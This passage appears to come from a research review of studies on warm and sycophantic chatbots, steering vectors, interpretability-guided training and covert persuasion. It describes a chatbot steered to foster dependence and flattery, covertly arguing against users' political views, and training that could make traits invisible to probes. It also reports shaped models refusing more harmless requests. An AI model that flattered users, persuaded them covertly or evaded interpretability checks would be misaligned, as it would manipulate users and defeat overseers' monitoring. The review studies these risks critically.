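| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
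| Feeling connected to and understood by the model | +10.3 |
| Reliance on it for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +11.0 |
| Whether AI assistants really are conscious | +4.9 |

Most of these effects are small, and they come from comparing a friendly chatbot with a deliberately distant one. An ordinary assistant is somewhere between the two, so a company that made one warmer would probably see less change.

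Memory had little effect on most measures, although users clearly noticed when the model had it. Even among users whose chatbot had no memory, the warmer versions were rated 13.2 points more personalised than the colder ones. Some users apparently took friendliness as a sign that the model remembered them.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction separate liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in gambling or drug use a person can pursue something more and more while enjoying it less. In the trial, Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model after each conversation. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over, which they call separation distress.

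In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session, while those of the warm versions fell by 0.17. People rated the two about equally helpful throughout. A company that tuned its chatbot on users' first impressions would therefore overestimate how much they would enjoy a warm one a month later.

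Separation distress, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and by an extra 0.6 points a week for each unit of steering strength. Over the same period, participants felt less and less understood, and this decline was faster with warmer versions. But most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Some sadness would be expected then, whether or not dependence had been building up all month.

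Conversation topic affected some outcomes more than steering did. People who discussed emotional subjects reported 8.6 points more reliance on the model than those who discussed policy, about three times the effect of the warmer versions. The gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. A deployer who wanted users to rely on a chatbot might therefore do more by encouraging them to talk about their troubles than by altering its activations.

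Participants who had used the warmer versions also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. The single-session group showed no significant effect of this kind a month later. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen described the result more strongly: "people actually sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less". The published result is based on what participants said they intended to do, and it is unknown how much companionship they later sought.

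The "attachment" measured in the trial may not be attachment in the psychological sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies in which a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo concluded that the evidence did not establish true attachment or a behavioural addiction. In attachment theory, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it in distress, use it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffer when separated from it. Kirk and colleagues' main measure has one question about separation, and their questions about reliance come fairly close to asking whether people turn to the chatbot in distress.

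The trial's results concern dependence. Addiction is an even stricter standard, which involves losing control over a habit, neglecting other things for it or continuing despite harm. The trial could hardly have detected any of these, because it fixed everyone's use at one short conversation a day and paid them £12 an hour for it.

### Saying goodbye

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment through participants' behaviour as well as their reported feelings. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. 44% chose to say goodbye. Their average separation distress was 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who did not, which suggests that answers to the question about sadness reflected real feelings.

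On average, though, users did not say goodbye significantly more often to the warmer versions than to the colder ones. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions, but it was also raised for the coldest one, which largely cancelled the difference in the averages. It isn't clear why people who had used the coldest version for a month wanted to say goodbye to it. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

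People were more likely to say goodbye to the model after a month of use than after one session. The odds ratio was 2.02, which corresponds to a rise in probability from roughly 28% to 44%. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, but if that were the whole explanation, the two groups should have done so about equally often. Since the groups were not randomised, this comparison is suggestive at best, and the trial's one behavioural measure only partly supports the self-reports.

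### One person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether liking and wanting rose or fell over time for each participant. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, a pattern Kirk and colleagues call decoupled dependency.

This pattern was more common with the warmer versions. The published figure is a "number needed to harm" of 23, a measure from epidemiology:

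number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with warm versions − risk with cold versions)

If the number needed to harm is 23, the difference in risk is 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the odds ratio of 1.28 that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies that about 25% of people who used a warm version showed signs of dependency, compared with about 21% of those who used a cold one. When the team compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version against people who discussed politics with a cold one, the number needed to harm was 11, a difference of about 9 points.

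The result is fragile. A person counts as showing the pattern even if both trends are almost flat, so the figure doesn't measure severity. The test was one-sided, with a p-value of 0.025. An ordinary two-sided test would have given 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

The overall share of 23.0% is not surprising in itself either. Wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of participants (0.68 × 0.41) would show both by chance, which is more than the 23.0% who did. Liking and wanting mostly moved together in this trial, and the case for dependency rests on the small difference between the warm and cold versions.

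### No gain in wellbeing, and a change in beliefs

Greater attachment might not be a concern if it came with better health or less loneliness. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month, and combined them into scores for emotional and social health. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out anything more than a very small average benefit or harm, but an average over the general population could still hide serious harm to a few vulnerable users.

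People felt 2.5 points more positive just after talking to a warm version than after a cold one, but this difference shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues think this was probably a missed benefit rather than direct damage, because the policy group had improved relative to people who used the chatbot once, while the emotional group had stayed about the same.

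The only beliefs that steering affected in the published results were about AI itself. After a month, people who used the warmer versions were more inclined to think that AI assistants seem conscious, and somewhat more inclined to think that they are conscious, though most participants still believed they are not. The increase in belief that they are conscious, of 4.9 points, did not appear in the group that had a single session.

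The training examples had favoured simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, so the warm versions probably implied fairly often that they had an inner life. But the questions were about AI assistants in general, and nobody had told the model to argue the point. A month with one steered chatbot slightly changed people's opinions on a contested subject through the chatbot's manner and what it implied about itself. This is far from showing that a steering vector can change someone's view of a tax or a political candidate.

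### The largest effects came at moderate strength

Engagement, attachment, seeing the model as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at a steering strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Poor prose probably does not explain it, because coherence ratings stayed steady. The trial tested no positive strengths other than 0.5 and 1, so the real peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

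The strength that works best is also less conspicuous than the maximum, which would help a deployer who wanted to escape notice. Steering may not have had much left to add, however. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale and found that they had become more relationship-seeking by about 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025, with no added steering vector, matched Llama steered at a strength of 0.28, which is more than halfway from ordinary Llama to the most effective strength in the trial.

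It is unclear how far the curve applies to current products. The trial used one open model from 2024, which was far smaller than the leading systems even when the trial ran. A more capable companion with a voice might create stronger attachment at the same level of warmth, but people who are used to friendly chatbots might respond less than the participants did in 2025.

### When users ask for a different manner

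The team chose steering over prompting partly because participants might persuade a prompted chatbot to drop its assigned manner. They tested this before the trial with simulated users, who interrupted conversations with requests such as "talk to me like we're close friends" or "act more like a tool". The prompted models' scores moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on the scale from 1 to 10, while the steered model's scores moved by less than 0.25. Unsteered Llama changed much as the prompted models did, so the steered model's resistance came from the steering vector.

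For covert use, the clearest advantage of steering over a system prompt is probably that a user who finds the chatbot too affectionate can't simply tell it to stop. But Kirk and colleagues tested this at strengths of 1.5 and −1.5, stronger than anything the participants encountered. If steering and text both add to the odds of a behaviour, as Bigelow and colleagues propose, a weak vector may not outweigh a user's request even though a strong one can. The test therefore doesn't establish that the chatbot would have kept its manner when asked to change it at 0.5, where attachment was highest.

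Resistance to users' requests could also expose a deployer's steering. A user who asks several times for a businesslike tone and keeps getting affection has good reason to suspect that something other than their request is controlling the chatbot's tone.

### Warmth and agreement

Increasing the vector's strength made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used only strengths from −1 to 1, so its participants met a smaller difference, but the score rose steadily with strength. The vectors for agreeable characters in *Playing Devil's Advocate* had no comparable effect, so whether a warmer model is also more sycophantic seems to depend on how engineers build the vector. A company that made its chatbot friendlier and tested only for friendliness could release one that also told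 users they were right much more often.

The trial's design therefore can't separate whether people became attached to the warm versions because they were warm or because they agreed with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated warmth from agreement in one of the experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 804 Americans to imagine themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Each person then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

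Endorsement raised people's willingness to return to the same source for advice by 13%. The warm style had no significant effect on that willingness or on how right people thought they were. This suggests that agreement may partly explain the UK trial's results too, though reading one reply about an imaginary quarrel is very different from a month of conversation.

In another of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Its users were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. The experiment tested the effects of sycophancy regardless of how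 a deployer produces it, so it is not evidence about steering vectors in particular.

"Dependence" in that paper's title has a limited meaning, since it is based on what people said after a single exchange. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval, so their results only compare an adviser who approved with one who disapproved. The UK trial is better evidence about dependence, but Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that the way a chatbot responds can distort a judgment that matters to the user. Together, the studies suggest that a vector for friendliness could make people surer of themselves when they are wrong, though neither experiment tested that whole sequence.

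### The persuasion results that have not appeared

The UK trial collected data on persuasion. Once a week, participants discussed a moral dilemma with the chatbot. They also discussed whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity and whether they were willing to continue in the study. These tasks could show whether people who become attached to a steered chatbot are also easier for it to persuade. Kirk and colleagues said they would report the results in a separate manuscript, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. People in the policy debates also rated their support for each policy before and after hearing the model argue for it, but the published results leave out these ratings too.

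Gausen suggested in her talk that an AI system might use the rapport it has built with someone to persuade them more effectively. She gave no findings from the trial on whether this happened.

The chatbot may not have affected donations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. They pledged an average of £25.80 after advice from a language model, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the experiment found no evidence that either kind of advice changed the amount. But those who received advice had only one conversation with their adviser, while the UK trial's unreported data come from people who had up to a month to grow fond of their chatbot.

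## Training a model's character with interpretability tools

Kirk and colleagues built the steering vector in the UK trial to control friendliness, but it made Llama more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Ordinary post-training has the same problem on a larger scale. Developers give a model hundreds of thousands of pairs of answers, marking one answer in each pair as better, and the model learns whatever the better answers have in common. That can include flattery or heavy formatting that nobody meant to reward.

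Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, propose using interpretability tools to examine such a dataset before training and choose which of its traits the model should learn. This is a form of interpretability-guided fine-tuning, in which researchers use probes, features or steering vectors to control what a model learns. They mostly use it to remove unwanted traits, but it can also strengthen them. The training changes the model's ordinary weights, so a company that used this method to train its chatbot to flatter users would not need to apply a steering vector or hide an instruction when the chatbot runs.

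### How a reward tilts a model

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows. It tries to raise the model's average reward, a number that stands for how good an answer is, while keeping the model close to where it started:

goal = average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the model's answers, and β sets how much it counts. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. That happens only when reward − β × log(new probability / original probability) is the same for every answer, which gives

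new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand sides still need rescaling to add up to 1. Training therefore shifts the original model towards high-reward answers, more strongly when β is small.

A single reward covers many qualities at once. Bhalla and colleagues treat it as a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as accuracy, politeness and flattery. If *s* is the score for a concept that the developer doesn't want to reward, the corrected reward is

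*r*′ = *r* − λ*s*

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the original model gives a flattering answer to some question 40% of the time and a plain one 60% of the time. The raters' preferences amount to a reward of 2 for the flattering answer and 1 for the plain one, *s* is 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the plain one, and β is 1.

| λ | Corrected reward for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
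|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 2 | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 0 | 20% |
| −1 | 3 | 83% |

At λ = 1 the model learns nothing about flattery from the raters, and at λ = 2 it becomes less flattering than it was before training. Reversing the sign, as in steering at run time, makes the model more flattering than the raters' preferences alone would.

Bhalla and colleagues applied the correction to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model. DPO measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and penalises it when this shift is small. The correction goes inside the penalty:

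penalty = −log σ(β × shift + λ × (*s* of preferred answer − *s* of rejected answer))

σ is again the logistic function. At the start of training the shift is 0. If the two answers are equally flattering, the pair pushes the model towards the preferred one with a force of 0.5, the slope of the penalty. If the preferred answer scores 1 higher for flattery and λ is 1, the force drops to 0.27, because flattery already accounts for part of the preference. If λ is −1 instead, the force rises to 0.73.

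### Finding what the data will teach

A developer first needs to know which concepts the data rewards. Bhalla and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs from Ai2, a non-profit research institute. Their main procedure has five steps:

1. Run a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features over both answers in every pair, and record how often each feature is active.
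2. Group the features that tend to be active together. This left 814 groups, each standing roughly for one concept.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 clusters according to which concepts appear in either answer, ignoring which answer the raters preferred.
4. Within each cluster, measure how much more often each concept appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and subtract the same measure for the rest of the dataset.
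5. Keep the differences that point the same way in both halves of the data, rank them, and show them to the developer in a viewer with example pairs and automatically written labels.

The subtraction in step 4 matters because preferred answers may be longer and so contain more of every concept. If a concept is stronger in the preferred answers by 0.30 in one cluster and by 0.05 elsewhere, only the difference of 0.25 counts as particular to that cluster. A companion procedure starts from users' questions and finds traits that the data rewards only for certain kinds of question.

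Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training the model and comparing its answers before and after. The main procedure's predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed. The companion procedure's predictions accounted for 58%, partly because many of its clusters made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The viewer showed that the preference data taught several behaviors Ai2 presumably never intended. Some pairs rewarded going along with harmful requests framed as fiction. Others rewarded praising people who asked about physics, inventing web links on sensitive subjects, and writing comic stories in which a character's flatulence kills fish. Ai2 (2026) points out that the tracing was possible only because it had published the individual preferred and rejected answers, along with intermediate versions of its models. When a company keeps its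 preference data private, only the company can run the same search.

### Four ways to intervene

After picking a concept, the developer can intervene at four points, including the reward and the training data. Reward shaping subtracts λ*s* from the reward, where *s* is a score for the concept, usually read from the model's activations with a probe, an autoencoder feature or a steering vector. Data filtering removes the examples that teach the trait, or only the words in them that teach it.

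Engineers can use activation steering during training to keep a model from learning flattery. They add the flattery vector while the model trains on flattering answers, then remove it before release. The vector already makes those answers likely, so training puts little pressure on the weights to change in that direction. Steering against flattery during training has the opposite effect, since the weights have to change more to produce the same answers.

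Inoculation prompting does the same with text. The developer adds an instruction such as "affirm the user's position" to the training examples, so that the model learns to associate flattery with the instruction rather than flatter as a general habit. The developer then leaves the instruction out when users talk to the model.

### Planting traits in 5% of the data

Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time, to check these methods against a known cause. The traits were conflict avoidance (declining to take a position on contested questions), overconfidence (making sweeping claims without admitting doubt), formality, cheerfulness and a habit of mentioning goblins. For each trait, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote about 5% of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning (87,000) and produced new pairs for about 5% of the preference data (13,680). In each new pair, the preferred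 answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral.

The models acquired all five traits. The goblin model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to unrelated test questions. Reward shaping, steering during training and inoculation prompting then substantially reduced the planted traits, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. Filtering out individual words was less reliable for every trait except goblins, because a trait like overconfidence isn't tied to a particular set of words.

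The team altered both stages of training because preference training alone can barely instil a trait that the model almost never shows. Under the tilt formula, if an answer's original probability is one in a million and the reward multiplies it by seven, the new probability is only seven in a million. A company that wanted an unusual trait would first have to supply examples of it, but a language model can write those cheaply.

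A vector can also be useful in training even if it steers poorly at run time. The conflict-avoidance vector was among the best at detecting its trait, with an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). But when the team added it to the running model, it scored 0.20 out of 2 for steering, while the overconfidence vector scored 1.58. Reward shaping needs the vector only to recognise the trait, and the model learns how to produce or avoid it during training. So a company might still be able to train a trait into a model even if its vector fails at steering.

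### Sycophancy in a real dataset

The methods worked less well on unintended traits that models learned from Dolci. Preference training hardly increased Llama's sycophancy on general tests, although Bhalla and colleagues had expected it to. The model was already highly sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning. Reward shaping brought it back to about that level, and stronger shaping damaged its abilities without reducing sycophancy further.

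The increase occurred only in physics. In one pair from the dataset, a user is confused about an experiment with light. The preferred answer opens by telling them that their confusion shows how deeply they are thinking, while the rejected answer goes straight to the physics. To measure the effect, the team gave the model nonsensical physics questions with fake equations, and GPT-5.5 rated how much each answer praised the user, from 1 to 7. The average rose from 1.32 before preference training to 2.18 after it. The strongest shaping lowered it to 1.80, reversing a little under half of the increase, but this reduction was not statistically significant.

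In *Predictive Data Debugging*, its account of the research, Goodfire says its usual tests had missed this sycophancy because the context was so narrow. A low overall sycophancy score is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot doesn't flatter users on a particular subject. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that shaping failed because the data had too few examples of flattery on other subjects, which made it hard to separate flattery from the physics. They tried only to reduce sycophancy, so the result doesn't show how easily a company could increase it.

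### Safeguards and the cost of strengthening them

Preference training also weakened the models' safeguards, and the interventions worked well against this. The first four columns of figures show how often each model gave a harmful response in safety tests, and the last shows how often it answered harmless requests.

| Model | Before preference training | Ordinary preference training | With 5% of examples filtered out | With reward shaping | Harmless requests answered: ordinary → shaped |
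|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% | 98.8% → 84.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 98.0% → 80.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 100% → 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 97.6% → 85.6% |

Shaping can push a trait beyond anything in the data, whereas filtering can only stop a model from learning what is there. All four shaped models gave fewer harmful responses than they had before preference training. They also kept more than 90% of the gain in ability, except Llama, which kept about 70%. But three of the four refused harmless requests more often, by 12 to 18 percentage points. Inoculation prompting produced no consistent improvement, so the team dropped it from this test.

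Bhalla and colleagues found that the effect of steering during training depended on which answers they steered. When they steered the preferred answers to strengthen refusal, the 70-billion-parameter model still gave harmful responses 17.9% of the time. When they instead steered the rejected answers, so that the vector accounted for how the data discouraged refusal, the rate was 8.8%. They think a model has an incentive to work around a vector that opposes what it learns from the data.

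### Playful everywhere, poetic on one subject

For personality, the team used shaping to strengthen traits. They extracted a vector for playfulness from Llama after supervised fine-tuning, then, throughout preference training, rewarded answers that matched it. Playfulness rose steadily with the strength of the shaping, but average scores on 17 reasoning tests fell by 0.3 points at strength 1, 3.3 at strength 8 and 10.7 at strength 32, where the model could solve almost no logic puzzles. If a company strengthened a trait this much across all subjects, both the company and its customers would probably notice the damage.

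The damage largely disappeared when the team restricted the shaping to one kind of task. A language model picked out about 6,400 pairs in which the preferred answer was creative writing, or 2.4% of the dataset, and the team rewarded a poetic style only in those. The model then wrote more metaphorically when users asked for stories or poems, and almost exactly as before otherwise. Its average reasoning score stayed within one point of the original at every strength. Its rating on a creative writing test rose by 40 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 56% of comparisons with the ordinary version.

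This may be the result that matters most for covert influence. A company could use the same method to train a chatbot to be deferential only about its own products, or overconfident only about one political question, and general ability tests would show nothing unusual. No one appears to have tried this, and it might not work as well as it did for a poetic style in creative writing, which is easy to recognise and suits that style. The failure with physics flattery shows that a trait and a subject can be hard to separate. The tests also covered only single answers, so they don't show whether a trait would stay confined to its subject over a long conversation.

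### Probes as the reward

In those experiments, the activations only adjusted a signal that came from preference data. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used activations as the main source of the reward. The team wanted to reduce made-up facts in the answers of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Checking each claim would normally require a stronger model with web search, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a limited set of examples this way and trained small probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations.

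One pair of probes finds factual claims in an answer and flags those that are probably false. Gemma then chooses whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and another pair of probes scores its retractions and corrections. Training rewards the attempts that score well if a language model also judges them readable and on topic. The scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training can raise its score only by changing what it writes, not how it represents things internally.

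The whole system produced 58% fewer made-up facts than the original model. Only 10 points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as Gemma wrote its answer, which reduced errors in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the benefit would therefore disappear if a company switched the probes off after training.

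Cost may be the more important result for a deployer. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800. The same approach could reward any quality that a probe can detect. Prasad and colleagues would like to regulate agreeableness and sycophancy next, but a company could reward these behaviours instead of limiting them.

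### Removing a concept while the model learns

Engineers can also delete a concept from the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn the task without it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoder features in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*. In one task, the training data linked the right answers to gender, and removing the gender features stopped the model from relying on that shortcut at all. In another, the model saw two multiple-choice questions at once and had to learn which one to answer, and the method worked in 12 of 16 versions of the task.

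The choice of concept matters more than the removal itself. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), blocking features that reflected quirks of medical records improved a model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to patients' deaths made them worse. A chatbot developer might make a less innocent choice and remove a concept such as doubt or criticism of the company while the model learns from customer conversations, though these experiments involved much simpler tasks.

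These training studies measured what models wrote, usually with another language model as the judge. None measured a change in users' beliefs or dependence on a chatbot. The studies show that a company could give a chatbot some of the traits that affected people in the experiments by Kirk and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, but they don't show that people would respond to the trained versions in the same way.

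### Goodfire's case for intentional design

Bhalla, Prasad and most of their co-authors work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the approach. The company is building the methods from *Anatomy of Post-Training* into Silico, a platform for developers who train models, and invites them to sign up for early access.

Goodfire co-founder Thomas McGrath argues in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) that developers now have to accept everything a dataset teaches. If they train a model on maths solutions written in pirate slang, it gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. McGrath wants developers to be able to teach the maths without the slang. He compares this change to the move from selective breeding to genetic engineering, and imagines a language model with a written constitution deciding what each training example should teach.

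This would let developers catch accidental sycophancy before users encounter it, which is better than testing a finished model and guessing at the cause. McGrath also says that broad character traits, such as caution, are relatively easy to shape with current tools. He describes the goal as models that "share our values", but the method works for any values the developer writes down.

### Does training on internals spoil them as a check?

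Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability as an independent test of models trained by other means, examining their internals for deception or other hidden faults. If developers also train on the internal signals, a model might learn to behave badly in ways the tools don't detect, and an auditor could then conclude little from finding no faults. Some researchers call training on such signals "the most forbidden technique".

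McGrath accepts that simple versions fail in this way. If engineers only block the direction for pirate slang, the model finds another way to represent it. He wants to avoid "fighting backprop" (the process that adjusts a model's weights during training) by leaving the model an easier way to succeed than evading the tool. He also suggests training with tools that take less compute, such as autoencoders, and keeping more powerful ones for testing, though he concedes that all such solutions are still hypothetical. The tools may also share assumptions, in which case training that defeats one could weaken the others.

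Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the concept ablation paper, defends the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether measures based on a model's internals are worse than others. He adds that interpretability hasn't yet proved reliable as a test, since he knows of no lie detector that he trusts. Critics in the comments replied that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. They expect companies to adopt any technique that seems to work unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour, and some worry that Goodfire will sell such techniques to the leading developers.

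The evidence so far is mildly reassuring but narrow. Prasad and colleagues found that their scoring probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. But they rewarded the model for good corrections and never penalised it when the probes that flag false claims fired, so training put little pressure on it to evade those probes. In the safeguards experiments, the refusal vector still worked after every kind of training except one. The exception was steering the preferred answers to strengthen refusal, which made the vector less effective, even when the team extracted a new one from the trained model.

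The danger also depends on whether the company wants to hide the trait. If it uses a probe to make a chatbot more flattering, training rewards the model for scoring high on flattery, so that probe, and perhaps others, should still detect the trait. A company that wanted to hide it could train the model to flatter, penalise it whenever a probe detected flattery, and keep retraining the probe as the model changed. Nanda expects this repeated retraining to eventually produce a model with traits that probes can no longer detect.

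## Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

A company could train or steer a chatbot to favour one side of a political question and still change nobody's mind. The most direct test of covert political argument in everyday use is a field experiment that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three arms, the groups that an experiment compares:

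- The covert arm used a chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- The control arm used an unmodified chatbot.
- The open arm used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert effect was about a tenth of the open one on the attitude scale and about a twentieth on the yes-or-no question.

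An effect as small as 0.034 is hard to distinguish from zero, even with this many people. If the arms were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two arms would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow the margin, though probably not enough to rule out zero. But the experiment was easily large enough to show that covert argument had a far smaller effect than the open conversation.

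The abstract describes the chatbot as "custom-built" and does not mention activation steering. A hidden instruction would be enough to produce the behaviour, and it suits the task better than steering because the chatbot has to recognise the topic, work out the user's view and argue against it. To copy this chatbot with steering, a deployer would need a probe to detect the topic and the user's opinion, and a rule for choosing the sign of the steering vector. Applying the result to steered models therefore assumes that people respond to covert argument in the same way whatever produces it.

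### Rare arguments or weak ones

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Those experiments pay people to have a political conversation with a model trying to change their minds. Outside the laboratory, people choose what to talk about, and "chatbots cannot force users into overt persuasion".

Kalla had worked on the same problem in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). It borrows a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, for whom a person must first receive a message and then accept it. In its simplest form, the idea gives

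average effect = share of people who receive the argument × average effect on those who do

A laboratory experiment sets the share to 1. In the field experiment, it depended on how many people brought up the policy. The overall effect of 0.034 is compatible with very different combinations:

| Share of the covert arm that received the argument | Implied effect on those people | Compared with the open conversation |
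|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 19% |
| 100% | 0.03 | 9% |

If few people heard the argument but it worked well on them, a company deploying the chatbot could persuade many more users by choosing a subject they raise every day, such as health, money or their relationships. Changing the subject would help less if nearly everyone heard the argument and wasn't persuaded.

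A deployer could also make its chatbot raise the subject unprompted. Golden Gate Claude did this with the Golden Gate Bridge, and users could hardly miss it. Exposure is therefore limited partly by how often a company can make its chatbot raise a subject without revealing what it is doing.

Simon (2026) makes a similar argument about political campaigns in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, saying that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This would make campaigning cheaper but not radically different.

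Unlike a campaign, a company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy people's attention, because its users come to it on their own. It only has to use some of that attention for a purpose they didn't choose. The covert arm tested roughly this situation, so its small result is more relevant to deployers than the campaign estimates are.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that real-world evidence of AI persuasion is missing, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This absence is better evidence about campaigns, whose messages other people can see, than about companies that adjust their own models. A one-point shift in opinion would also be nearly impossible to detect without a control group.

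### Covert argument in assigned conversations

The open conversation also differed from the covert arguments in other ways. Everyone assigned to the open conversation received it, and it stayed on the subject throughout. Velez and colleagues may also have measured its effect sooner, before it had time to fade. Openness alone probably explains little of the gap. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, found that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the AI's effect.

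Two experiments on moral views separate secrecy from exposure more clearly, because both assigned people to discuss the subject with a chatbot that had an undisclosed slant. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9. Each person then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For another four scenarios, a second chatbot talked with them about subjects unrelated to morality.

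| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes persisted for two weeks. The abstract describes them as growing stronger, but the further movement after the first day was not statistically significant.

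The size of the effect is uncertain because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again. The neutral scenarios are a weak control for this, because their average mixes high and low first ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out.

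They also conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. They base this on participants rating the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This is a weak test of awareness, because a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it.

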